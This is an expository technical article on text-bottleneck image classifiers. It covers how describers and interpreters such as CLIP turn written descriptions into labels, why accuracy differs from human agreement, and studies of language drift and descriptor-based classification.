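# What a Description Means to the Model That Reads It: Interpreters in Text-Bottleneck Image Classifiers

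## How a written description becomes a label, and what shared meaning requires

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Most classifiers learn a category from many labelled pictures. In few-shot classification the program gets only a handful, which can fit many different concepts. Four photographs of red mugs on wooden tables illustrate "mug", "red thing" and "thing on a table" equally well, whereas words can name the concept directly. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) note that a single image often contains many visual concepts, and that a learner who has only examples cannot be sure which one the teacher meant.

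A text-bottleneck classifier uses example pictures to write a description of a concept, say "a red mug", then labels new pictures using only the description. A person can read the description, see what the classifier has learned, and correct it. But this works only if the description picks out the same pictures for the classifier as for the person, which depends on the component that applies it.

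### From four pictures to a label

In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) built a classifier of this kind for synthetic images of coloured shapes. It receives four examples of a concept and must predict whether a fifth image is also an example. One concept is "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and the images also contain unrelated shapes.

The work falls to two components. A describer looks at the four examples and proposes descriptions, written w. An interpreter, written f(x, w), takes an image x and a description w and returns a score, here the probability that the image fits the description. Suppose the describer proposes "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" and also "a blue circle", and two of the four blue shapes happen to be squares. The interpreter might give the longer description scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 on the examples, and give "a blue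 circle" 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The program keeps the description with the lowest total loss:

$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j} L\big(f(x_j, w),\, y_j\big)$$

Here y_j is the known label of example x_j, and L is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the longer description has a loss of about 0.54 and "a blue circle" has a loss of about 4.12, so the longer one is chosen. The label of the fifth image x′ is then f(x′, w*). Andreas and colleagues drew ten candidate descriptions for each concept.

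When all the examples are positive, the formula does not penalize overly broad descriptions such as "a shape", which also fits all four images. The describer keeps them out instead, since it learned from specific captions and is unlikely to propose vague ones.

Once the program has chosen w*, the examples can affect the prediction only through w*. This is the text bottleneck. In the shapes experiment the concept has to pass through text, whereas in *Caption Bottleneck Models* the image does. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have a multimodal model write several captions for each image, delete class names and broader category terms, and train a text classifier on what remains. They use text to avoid leakage. Older concept-bottleneck models pass along numerical scores for named concepts, and the exact score for "red wing" can carry information about the species that has nothing to do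 with wings. Discrete text from a captioner that the classifier cannot influence prevents this.

But it does not determine how a text classifier interprets the words. A classifier trained on captions and labels can give a word whatever weight helps predict the label, which may differ from the weight a human reader would give it.

### What applies the words

An interpreter can be a network trained for the task on images and matching descriptions, as in the shapes experiment. It can also be a contrastive vision-language model, such as CLIP, which turns the image and the text into separate vectors and measures their similarity. A program executor runs a formal program by fixed rules over the outputs of classifiers for basic words such as "red". A generative multimodal model takes the image and a question about the description and generates a text answer. A person can also be the interpreter,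 reading the description and sorting the pictures.

Some tasks have an exact interpreter. Andreas and colleagues also tested string editing, where the description can be a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text) that a standard engine runs exactly as written. Images have no such engine because, as they remark, nobody can hand-write a program that recognises a small dog. Every automatic interpreter of images is therefore partly learned, and the learned part can misinterpret a word without any visible error in the description.

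CLIP is the most widely used frozen interpreter, and its scoring rule is simple. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the similarity between that image and everyone else's. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. With u(x) for the image vector and v(w) for the text vector,

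$$s(x,w)=\frac{u(x)\cdot v(w)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(w)\rVert}, \qquad \hat{w}=\arg\max_{w\in W} s(x,w)$$

where W is the list of candidate texts. CLIP picks the text with the highest score. To get probabilities, it multiplies the similarities by a learned constant, which training caps at 100, and normalises the results so that they sum to one. Very small differences can become confident answers this way. If one text scores 0.31 and its only rival 0.29, the probabilities at the cap are about 88% and 12%.

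When CLIP serves as f(x, w), its score is comparative. Turning the score for a single description into a yes or no requires a rival text or a threshold, and a different rival can flip the label even when the image and description stay the same. The choice of rival is therefore part of the interpreter. Training also reinforces the use of any feature in a picture that helps match it with its caption. If captions that contain "striped" tend to accompany outdoor scenes, then grass and sky are useful evidence for "striped". How far this happens for any given word is an empirical question, but the training objective does not prevent it.

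### Accuracy is not agreement

Researchers nearly always report task accuracy, which compares the interpreter's labels with the true labels. Agreement compares the interpreter's labels with those that a person gives from the same text. Writing h(x, w) for the person's label and counting over n test images,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i,w)=y_i], \qquad \text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i,w)=h(x_i,w)]$$

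(the symbol **1** counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, once f's score has become a yes or no).

An interpreter's accuracy and its agreement with a person are easy to confuse because they coincide when the description is right and everyone applies it properly. They differ when the description is poor. Suppose the concept is still "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" but the describer has written only "a blue shape". Of 100 test images, 50 show the concept, 30 show a blue shape with no yellow triangle nearby, and 20 show nothing blue. A person who applies the text says yes to 80 images and is right about the concept on 70. An interpreter that uses "a blue shape" as a kind of code for the full concept labels all 100 images correctly, so its accuracy is 100%, but it agrees with the person on only 70%, and its description misleads anyone who relies on it. An interpreter that says yes to the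 same 80 images as the person has 70% accuracy and 100% agreement, and its errors are the describer's fault.

A classifier can even keep its high accuracy without the descriptive words. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) substituted random words for the descriptive phrases in the texts that CLIP scores, kept the class names, and got about the same accuracy.

Accuracy constrains agreement only loosely. If a person and an interpreter each label 90% of images correctly with yes or no, their agreement can lie anywhere between 80%, when they never err on the same image, and 100%, when they always do. Even two readers whose errors are independent will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this chance overlap with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

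$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the observed overlap and c_exp the overlap expected by chance. An observed overlap of 91% in the example gives a kappa of 0.5, and 82% gives zero. Their measure counts only whether two observers are both right or both wrong. With yes/no labels this is the same as giving the same answer, but with sixteen categories it is not, since one observer can call a cat a dog while the other calls it a boat.

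They compared sixteen image-recognition networks with people on altered pictures and found that the networks' errors were more alike than people's errors were. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Those networks are now old, but Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used 80 black silhouettes to run a similar comparison on 45 models, including recent commercial ones. Thirty-four models named the objects more accurately than the human observers did, but only four of them matched the consistency found between people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found no model that came near the human level on distorted photographs. The two studies used different pictures and models, so the four exceptions may well be real.

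All these experiments used category names such as "cat" or "chair", not descriptions, so they apply to text-bottleneck classifiers only by analogy. They do show that a model as accurate as a person may not apply a word as a person does. They also provide the right baseline for a model's agreement with people, which is the level of agreement between two people rather than 100%, since people differ over what words cover.

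### Three requirements, each stricter than the last

Agreement depends on which images one tests. Xu and colleagues point out that two observers can look alike on easy images simply because neither errs often. Shared meaning must therefore be a matter of degree, and it helps to define the degrees in advance.

The weakest requirement for shared meaning is that the interpreter and a person give the same labels to test images from the same source as the examples. A stronger requirement is that they also agree on images built or chosen to break the usual correlations. The strictest also requires the interpreter's response to stay the same when a description is reworded without changing its meaning.

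The word "striped" shows what the added images do. Suppose that every striped object in a test set is outdoors (deckchairs, awnings, zebras) and every plain object is indoors. An interpreter that returns yes for "striped" exactly when a picture is outdoors would then agree with a person on every image, so the test set could not reveal the error.

| Image | Person's label for "striped" | Interpreter's label | Ordinary set | Balanced set |
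|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped object, outdoors | yes | yes | 100 images | 50 images |
| Plain object, indoors | no | no | 100 images | 50 images |
| Striped object, indoors | yes | no | 0 images | 50 images |
| Plain object, outdoors | no | yes | 0 images | 50 images |
| **Agreement** | | | **100%** | **50%** |

The first image of a striped shirt on an indoor chair exposes the interpreter's error, but only to someone who looks at that image, since average agreement falls only from 200 out of 200 to 200 out of 201. Real collections are messier, and their averages are just as misleading. If the two combinations that expose the error make up 4% of the images, agreement is 96%, which most people would consider a success even though the interpreter has the word completely wrong. The figure to report is agreement on that 4%, which is zero.

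Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a version of this that anyone can run. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned the positions. The moons were also smaller, so a rule that counted white pixels would have fitted the training images too. Detecting that rule requires varying the shapes' sizes, because moving them leaves the pixel count unchanged. In general, a set of constructed test images is designed to exclude only the wrong readings that its makers thought of. Someone has to consider "outdoors" as a possible reading before anyone will test for it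 with images of stripes indoors.

### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Testing the requirement about wording takes different phrasings as well as different images. An interpreter might handle "striped" perfectly, indoors and out, but fail on "covered in stripes". If so, its success with "striped" depends more on that string of letters than on the meaning the two phrases share. Stability across wordings shows little by itself, however. An interpreter that outputs yes for everything never changes its answer, and one that treats "striped" as "outdoors" may treat "covered in stripes" the same way. An interpreter therefore has to meet this requirement in addition to the other two.

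CLIP-type models can rank images very differently for descriptions that mean the same thing. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) slightly altered 190 search queries and compared how several of these models ranked roughly a million video frames. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results heavily. Even adding a full stop, which doesn't change a query's meaning, had some effect. They estimated overall instability at 0.568, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with nothing in common.

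In *PRSM*, Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) measured how particular kinds of rewording change which images CLIP ranks highest for a caption. When a language model paraphrased the whole caption, about 64 of the top 100 images stayed in the top 100. Swapping "an image of" for "a picture of" kept about 89. Replacing two descriptive attributes, such as "young" and "female", with synonyms kept about 63. Schlegel and colleagues concede that some of the loss from synonyms may be legitimate, because few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

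These studies measure rankings, but a text-bottleneck classifier needs labels. An image that slips from 90th place to 140th may still get a positive label. In a large collection, many pictures can fit a query about equally well, which makes their order close to arbitrary. So a 36% turnover in the top 100 does not mean that 36% of labels would flip. Still, words that tell a person looking at a photo nothing can also affect labels. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, just by writing "A photo of a" before each class name.

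### Why no finite test is enough

The extension of a description is the set of images to which a reader applies it. Suppose an interpreter and a person agree on whether a description applies to each of 200 images in a set of 1,000. The interpreter could still apply it to any subset of the other 800, so 2^800 extensions fit the evidence equally well, and only one is the person's. Testing more images reduces that number, but more than one extension remains possible as long as any image is untested, and people keep taking new photographs.

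If the 200 images are a random sample and the two readers agree on all of them, we can be 95% confident that they differ on less than about 1.5% of images from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to images from other sources, such as a shop catalogue, where the striped things are indoors. Even within the same source, a systematic misreading could still affect the small share of images on which the readers may differ.

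The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a related worry about translation. A linguist who hears a word whenever a rabbit runs past cannot tell from that alone whether it means the rabbit or some part of it. People face the same uncertainty when they talk to each other, but they tend to generalise in similar ways, so they can usually assume that a stranger who has called fifty striped things "striped" will also use the word for a striped shirt indoors. That assumption is not safe for a network that learned its words by matching captions to pictures. Agreement on a test set is therefore evidence of shared meaning only to the extent that the set could have exposed wrong readings. A thousand more pictures of striped deckchairs on the beach would add almost nothing, because they could not show whether the network takes "striped" to mean "on a beach".

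## An interpreter trained for the task: Learning with Latent Language

Andreas and colleagues trained their interpreter to apply words to coloured shapes using a single set of captions, then kept its weights fixed. This makes it easier to examine than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million texts, too many for anyone to read. One can identify the exact sentences from which this interpreter learned its words and check how closely it follows them.

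### Training, search and prediction

The training data are tasks that already have descriptions. Each one consists of example pictures, labels and a caption w that states the concept. The first phase adjusts the interpreter's weights, written η, so that the captions lead to the right labels:

$$\eta^{*}=\arg\min_{\eta}\sum_{i,j}L\big(f(x_{ij};\eta,w_i),\,y_{ij}\big)$$

Here i runs over the tasks and j over the pictures in each task. The captions are given, and only η can change.

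The describer, which Andreas and colleagues call a proposal model and write q, learns from the same tasks in the opposite direction. Its weights λ change so as to make the real caption as probable as possible, given the example pictures:

$$\lambda^{*}=\arg\max_{\lambda}\sum_{i}\log q\big(w_i\mid x_{i1},\dots,x_{in};\lambda\big)$$

The describer averages the vectors of the example pictures and generates a sentence from the average, word by word. It learns to imitate captions, and nothing in its objective rewards it for helping the interpreter.

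A new task comes without a caption, so the program draws descriptions from q (ten for pictures, a hundred for the string-editing tasks below), keeps the one with the lowest loss under f on the examples, and uses it to label new inputs. This search is crude, but sentences are discrete, so the program cannot improve one in small steps as it would a weight.

For pictures, the interpreter is a short formula:

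$$f(x,w)=\sigma\big(t(w)\cdot r(x)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A recurrent network reads the description word by word and produces the text vector t(w). The picture vector r(x) comes from a network pretrained on photographs, followed by two layers trained on the shapes. A dot product of 2 between the vectors gives a match probability of 0.88, 0 gives 0.5, and −2 gives 0.12. Unlike CLIP's score, this probability doesn't require other descriptions for comparison, because training sets what counts as a match. But the recurrent network has to fit the whole description into one vector, which can lose word order.

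### Four pictures and a caption

The pictures come from ShapeWorld, a generator of artificial scenes. Each scene contains four or five shapes, and each concept is a spatial relation between two of them, such as "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". A grammar generates the captions from a 30-word vocabulary. Andreas and colleagues trained on 9,000 tasks and tested on 1,000, half of which had concepts absent from training. The fifth picture shows the concept half the time, so guessing scores 50%.

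| Method | What the picture vector is multiplied by | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | a vector fitted to the new task's examples | 59% |
| Meta-learning | the average of the four example pictures' vectors | 64% |
| Meta-learning with captions as extra training | the same average | 64% |
| Latent language | the vector of the best inferred description | 70% |
| True description supplied | the vector of the grammar's caption | 78% |

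The comparison with meta-learning is the cleanest because both methods use the same formula, but meta-learning represents the concept with an average of pictures and the latent-language classifier uses a sentence. The latent-language classifier scores six points higher. It also generalizes to new concepts. On the validation tasks, it scored 70% on concepts seen in training and 72% on new ones, while multitask learning scored 64% and 49%.

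The last row is the most informative about the interpreter. When the description is true, accuracy is the same as agreement with an exact reader of the grammar's English, so the interpreter agrees with that reader on 78% of test pictures. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is 0.56. The full system falls 30 points short of perfect accuracy, with 8 points due to the describer's mistakes and 22 to the interpreter's.

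The dot product is probably not the main cause. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) used the same formula for simpler ShapeWorld concepts that concern single objects, such as "red triangle" or "blue or yellow". Given the true concept, its interpreter labelled 99.8% of pictures correctly. A relation between two shapes among several others is harder to represent with two vectors, and features learned from photographs may not help.

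### Right labels from wrong descriptions

Andreas and colleagues note that the inferred descriptions rarely match the true ones, even though the labels are often right. They offer two reasons. The first is that the description language is ambiguous, in that more than one sentence can fit the same pictures. In one of their examples, the true caption is "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", and the describer wrote "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse", which gives a reader the same information.

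Sentences can also fit the same four pictures and still mean different things. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) treat a concept as a set of attributes and collect every set that is consistent with the examples. They point out that a new picture can be labelled safely if all of these sets give it the same label, so a describer that picks the wrong set still gets that picture right. Its mistake shows up only on a picture that the sets label differently, and a person who took the description for the concept would get that picture wrong too.

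The second reason is that part of a caption can be enough. If the concept involves a circle and the new picture has none, the correct answer is no, and any description that mentions a circle will produce that answer, even if the rest is wrong. A person applying the faulty description would usually say no too, so the interpreter and the person agree on pictures like this one.

Pictures that do show the concept are more troubling. In another printed example, the true caption is "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", but the describer produced "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle". The interpreter correctly accepted the fifth picture. A person who applied the inferred text strictly would have rejected it, unless it contained a red semicircle in the right place. A dot product can give this kind of partial credit, because a strong match on "red shape" and "to the right of"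 can outweigh a missing semicircle.

The paper's appendix includes six shape examples, which Andreas and colleagues say they did not hand-pick. One inferred description is equivalent to the true one, one is slightly broader ("a pentagon" for "a magenta pentagon"), and four name the wrong objects or relations. The researchers did not ask people to label pictures using the inferred descriptions. If these six are typical, people would probably have scored below the interpreter's 70%, even while applying the words correctly.

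### Editing words by rule

The second experiment replaces the classifier with a string editor. It is given five words before and after a rule is applied, such as "replace every o with un", and has to apply the same rule to a sixth. Andreas and colleagues generated the rules at random and paid people online to describe them, which produced 3,000 training tasks with English descriptions. Each rule also exists as a regular expression, so they could train a second system on those expressions and compare the two.

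The figures below are the share of validation tasks in which the output was exactly right. Without any description, the meta-learning baseline scored 66%.

| Description and how the system applied it | English | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| The describer's first choice, learned interpreter | 66% | 60% |
| The best of 100 inferred, learned interpreter | 80% | 76% |
| Supplied with the task, learned interpreter | 75% | 88% |
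| Inferred, exact engine | n/a | 90% |

The supplied English came from people, and the supplied regular expressions were the true rules.

In the English column, the system oddly did better with its own descriptions (80%) than with people's (75%). Andreas and colleagues explain this by noting that some annotators wrote useless text, such as "I have no idea", though the result could also suggest that the interpreter understands the system's wording better than ordinary English. The annotators had to transform the sixth word correctly before they were asked for the rule, so they had probably understood it, but nothing required them to describe it properly. Among the nine string examples in the appendix, one human description is just the letter "e" and another is plainly wrong.

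A rough calculation shows that the more mundane explanation is sufficient. Suppose the interpreter scores 80% with usable human text and 18% with useless text, which is the score for leaving every word unchanged. Useless descriptions would need to make up only about 8% of the set to lower the average to 75%. The results with regular expressions also support this explanation. The expressions supplied with the task are always right, and the interpreter scored 88% with them, compared with 76% with inferred ones.

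The comparison also favors the inferred descriptions, because the program could test a hundred of them against the five examples and keep the best, whereas it used each human description without testing it. When the program used only the describer's first choice, accuracy was 66%, compared with 75% for the human text. So the 80% doesn't show that the interpreter has a dialect of its own.

The printed examples, however, do show something like one. The interpreter's output can be compared with what each inferred rule produces when one applies it by hand. In five of the nine cases the two are identical. These are the other four:

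| Inferred description | Word | Applied literally | Interpreter's output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change all o to un | regulation | regulatiunn | regulatinun | regulatiunn |
| drop last two and add nl | initials | initianl | initialnl | initialnl |
| when a letter is preceded by a g, e is added after that letter | rag | rag | rage | rage |
| change last to mu if consonant | prompters | promptermu | promptemu | promptemu |

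In the first row, the description is right but the interpreter applies it incorrectly. In the other three, the description is wrong, or at best loose, but the interpreter still produces the right answer. Over all nine words, the interpreter is correct on seven. Apart from the first row, its only error comes from faithfully applying a wrong description. It agrees with a literal reader on only five words, or six if "last" in the bottom row may mean the last two letters. Nine cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a description can be wrong as English and still work for the interpreter that selected it.

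Two things probably contribute. The interpreter learned from people's loose descriptions of rules, so it may have picked up what such phrases tend to go with rather than what they literally mean. The search also keeps whichever text makes the interpreter reproduce the five examples, even if no other reader would reproduce them from that text. With a hundred candidates, some will fit by chance.

With inferred regular expressions, the exact engine scored 90% and the learned interpreter 76%. Part of that gap may come from better selection, since an engine that runs candidates exactly can also reject bad ones more reliably. Andreas and colleagues conclude that one should use a complete and accurate engine whenever one exists. No such engine exists for English, and their best result without one was 80%.

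### A treasure hunt that leaves the description behind

In the third experiment, an agent looks for buried treasure on small maps. The treasure always lies at a fixed position relative to some landmark, but the agent isn't told which. It trains on 250 tasks with human directions and then faces 50 new ones. The describer has no examples to work from, so it guesses 100 directions. The agent tries them, and the program keeps the one that earns the most reward. Some of the directions it keeps are almost identical to the human ones, such as "reach cell to the right of the triangle", where a person had written "reach square one right of triangle".

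Andreas and colleagues then let the agent keep learning from rewards on the new task, which improved its results further. They take the improvement as a sign that the interpreter had overfit the training maps. The extra training also ends the text bottleneck, because the new task now changes the weights as well as the choice of words. After enough of it, a reader can no longer be sure that the direction the agent started with describes what the agent does.

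### What ties the words to people

Apart from that final tuning, two features of the design keep the interpreter's use of words close to ours. First, the training descriptions came from people or a grammar, so the interpreter could lower its loss only by responding to words as they were used in those descriptions. Second, its weights stay frozen after training, so learning a new concept can change which description is chosen but not how the interpreter responds to it. This ties the interpreter to its training captions, including any shortcuts they allow, but guarantees nothing beyond them, so an interpreter trained on 30 words has learned nothing about any others.

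If the describer and interpreter are trained together to produce correct labels, without captions, the words can come to mean anything. Mu and Goodman trained two networks this way, using the same interpreter formula. A "teacher" network receives ten examples of a ShapeWorld concept and ten counterexamples, and sends a message of up to five symbols from an alphabet of fourteen. A "student" network then sorts a different set of pictures using only that message. The symbols have no meaning before training, which adjusts both networks to make the student's labels correct.

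The pair developed a private code. The usual message for "red triangle" was "deeee" (Mu and Goodman assigned the letters for readability), and the symbol e also appeared in messages for green ellipses. The student labelled 88% of pictures correctly for concepts from training and 75% for new ones. For shapes, the code was a poor substitute for the true concept descriptions, which had given 99.8%.

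The code did at least as well as English on photographs of birds. The student scored 88% on familiar species and 73% on new ones, while an interpreter trained on human captions scored 79% and 71%. The human captions were at a disadvantage because each described one bird and might mention features that others of its species lacked. Still, someone who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to suspect that only one of the systems used English.

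Such a code is not easy to translate afterwards either. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) describes an attempt to extract a dictionary from ShapeWorld codes by matching recurring symbol sequences with parts of the concepts. One of the resulting lists pairs "32" with both "circle" and "rectangle", and "22" with both "square" and "triangle".

Starting from English does not necessarily prevent this, as Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They used translation, where drift is easy to measure. They took one network already trained to translate French into English and another already trained to translate English into German, then trained the two together only to make the correct German sentence as probable as possible. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51 for the German but fell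 from 27.18 to 12.38 for the intermediate English.

When they froze the first network and trained only the second, the German still reached 22.37 and the English did not change, so most of the gain was available without degrading the English. They could also repair most of the damage during joint training by rewarding the first network for plausible English that matched a picture of the scene. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in repeated rounds. Each round copies the system, trains the copy on the task, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's output.

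But good English is not enough either, as *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) found by testing its systems on people. A speaker network describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick the right one. The listener is either the network that trained alongside the speaker or a human, and chance accuracy is 50%.

| Speaker | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
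|---|---|---|
| Code learned from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning network, retrained freely for success | 82% | 62% |
| Frozen captioning network, with a trained choice among 20 captions | 83% | 86% |
| Human captions, with only the choice trained | 88% | 92% |
| Human captions, with both networks' vision trained as well | 96% | 88% |

In the last two rows, every message is a caption that a person wrote for the target picture, so the English is correct. Yet as more parts of the two networks were trained together, they did better with each other and worse with people. In one test the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People could only guess which scene it meant, but the partner network picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the networks had come to use the sentence to mean something more, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture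 was darker. They call this pragmatic drift, and checking the captions for grammar or truth would not detect it.

The third row is closest to Andreas and colleagues' design, in which a frozen network writes candidate sentences and a selection step picks one. Of the speakers that had to write their own captions, it also did best with people. Freezing only the interpreter gives less protection. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained one of their captioning networks to succeed with a fixed listener, it reached 80% with that listener but 68% with people.

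*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) traces such drift to listener networks that make confident choices even for sentences unlike any they have seen. A speaker can then find strange sentences that happen to work, though using a group of separately trained listeners makes this harder. But in *Know your audience* (2022), a speaker trained against pairs of fixed listeners showed little drift in grammar or meaning. In *Learning with Latent Language*, the describer never trains against the interpreter, so the only pressure toward drift comes from choosing among ten or a hundred candidate descriptions.

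### Do the descriptions earn their place?

A different challenge is that the classifier may not need to write anything down. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, argue that captions help mainly by improving the picture vectors during training. Their method, language-shaped learning, compares new pictures with an average of the example pictures, as meta-learning does. During training, though, the same average must also allow a small language model to reproduce the caption:

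$$\arg\min_{\theta,\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{captions}}(\theta,\phi)\Big]$$

The weights θ belong to the picture network and φ to the language model, and λ here sets how much the captions count. The method discards the language model after training and labels new pictures without using any descriptions. It runs up to fifty times faster than a method that has to write and test sentences.

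Mu and colleagues compared the three approaches on ShapeWorld and on a harder task, in which the system receives one photograph of each of five bird species and must classify new photographs by species.

| Method | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning, no captions | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Latent language | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Language-shaped learning | 67.3% | 61.2% |

On ShapeWorld, the two methods that use captions scored too similarly to rank. On birds, the text bottleneck did worse than using no language. Mu and colleagues attribute this to scarce captions, since they allowed only twenty per species. The describer then produced sentences with factual errors, which carry over to a classifier that must work from those sentences. Mu and colleagues' versions of latent language and the meta-learning baseline both scored three to four points below the original results on ShapeWorld,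 so the comparison is probably fair.

The third row of the first table above shows their earlier counterpart, in which adding caption prediction to meta-learning's training did not improve results on the test set. Mu and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the original design, which used separate networks for the example pictures and the new picture. Only the network for the example pictures learned from captions.

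If better picture vectors explain the gain from 64% to 70%, that gain is weak evidence that the interpreter uses its descriptions. But replacing the inferred descriptions with true captions raises accuracy from 70% to 78% without changing any weights, so the interpreter's decisions must depend partly on the words. Mu and colleagues also trained two ShapeWorld picture networks from scratch, and the better one raised the latent-language result only to 67.9%, which suggests that using features learned from photographs was not the main obstacle.

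For accuracy alone, language-shaped learning looks like the better choice, but it gives up the purpose of the text bottleneck, which was to let people change the labels by correcting the text. One could keep the language model and have it print a caption for each new concept, but no label depends on the caption, so correcting it would change nothing.

### Interpreters that come ready-made

Newer systems mostly start from a large model that already handles both pictures and text, instead of training an interpreter on thousands of captioned tasks. *VT-FSL* (2025) has such a model write a definition of a class from a few pictures and the class name. It instructs the model to rely primarily on the name and use the pictures to refine the definition. This is sensible for recognising known classes, but a definition of "painted bunting" may then depend more on the model's earlier training than on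 the examples.

Ogata and colleagues leave out the concept's name. Their benchmark supplies one picture of an unfamiliar concept and a few pictures that lack it, and one of their procedures uses a single off-the-shelf model for every step. In three separate calls, the model lists attributes that might define the concept, eliminates those that the counterexamples rule out, and applies the remaining attributes to a new picture. The procedure follows the same sequence of describing, selecting and interpreting as Learning with Latent Language (2017), but with no training for the task.

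On Ogata and colleagues' synthetic creatures, Gemini 4 Argon reached 90% and GPT-6.1 Terra 89%. Scores are averaged over positive and negative pictures, so guessing gives 50%. Those two scores come from a simpler, single-prompt procedure in which the models were told that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern. The best open-weight model reached 67%. Many models could not work out the defining attribute even when Ogata and colleagues gave them a correct list of what each picture contained, so the errors often came from inference rather than perception. *Show Me Examples* (2026) likewise reports that general-purpose models do surprisingly poorly at finding what a small set of pictures has in common, and that a model trained for the task does better.

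A ready-made model has at least not developed a code with a partner for this task. But when the same model writes and applies the description, its mistakes about a word can cancel out. If it takes "striped" to include spots, it may describe a spotted animal as striped, use that description to find other spotted animals, and score perfectly, even though a person given the same description would look for stripes.

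## CLIP scoring written descriptors, and random words that score as well

When one model writes a description and another applies it, their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) used GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, to write short descriptions of each class, and CLIP to apply them without further training.

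### One score for each descriptor

The method starts by asking GPT-3 which features help to distinguish a class in a photo. For a lemur, the answers include "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". These phrases are the class's descriptors. The program adds each one to the class name, giving texts such as "lemur, which has a long tail", and CLIP compares every text with the picture. The score for class c is the average:

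$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi\big(x,\,t(c,d)\big),\qquad \hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\,s(c,x)$$

D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c, t(c, d) is the text that joins the class name to descriptor d, and φ is CLIP's similarity between picture and text. Dividing by the length of the list lets classes have different numbers of descriptors.

On their project page, Menon and Vondrick show the scores for one picture of food, with similarities multiplied by 100. For "ceviche", the descriptor "served with onions, peppers, and cilantro" scores 28.7, "a dish of seafood" scores 28.5, and three others score between 27.6 and 28.2. "Ceviche" averages 28.17, "cannoli" 25.54 and "bibimbap" 23.22, so the classifier labels the picture ceviche.

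Since the class score is just an average, anyone can see which descriptors raised it. Menon and Vondrick therefore call the classifier "explainable by construction". In their example, a person can tell that it labelled a picture "tiger" because of the stripes, not the tail. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) still describe the design in similar terms in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, calling it a training-free language bottleneck.

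In the ceviche example, "chocolate chips", from the cannoli list, scores 27.6 on the picture, the same as "marinated in citrus juice" does for ceviche. A high score therefore doesn't prove that CLIP has detected the feature. Every text also contains the class name, so the score can't be used to tell how much of the match comes from the descriptor.

Menon and Vondrick kept the class name with each descriptor because many descriptors are relative. A mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But they also found that some descriptors match images in unexpected ways. In CLIP, "Jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" strongly matches stock photos of jaguars, especially ones with the word "stock" printed on them.

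On ImageNet, with the ViT-B/32 image encoder, the method scored 62.97%, compared with 58.46% for the class name alone. But much of that gain depended on a weak baseline. When Roth and colleagues began every text with "A photo of a", CLIP scored 62.01% without descriptors and 63.12% with them. When Menon and Vondrick gave both methods the 80 handwritten templates from the original CLIP work, the gain shrank to 0.39 percentage points.

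### Replacing the descriptors with noise

Roth and colleagues asked whether even the remaining gain came from the descriptors' meaning. They first pooled all of GPT-3's descriptors for a dataset, drew a small random set, and gave that same set to every class. A waffle and a plate of sushi might both be given "webbed feet", a phrase GPT-3 had produced for Peking duck. Descriptors that are the same for every class cannot help a reader tell the classes apart. Yet ViT-B/32 averaged 58.16% over eight datasets with the shared set and 58.56% with each class's own descriptors. Plain CLIP averaged 57.34%.

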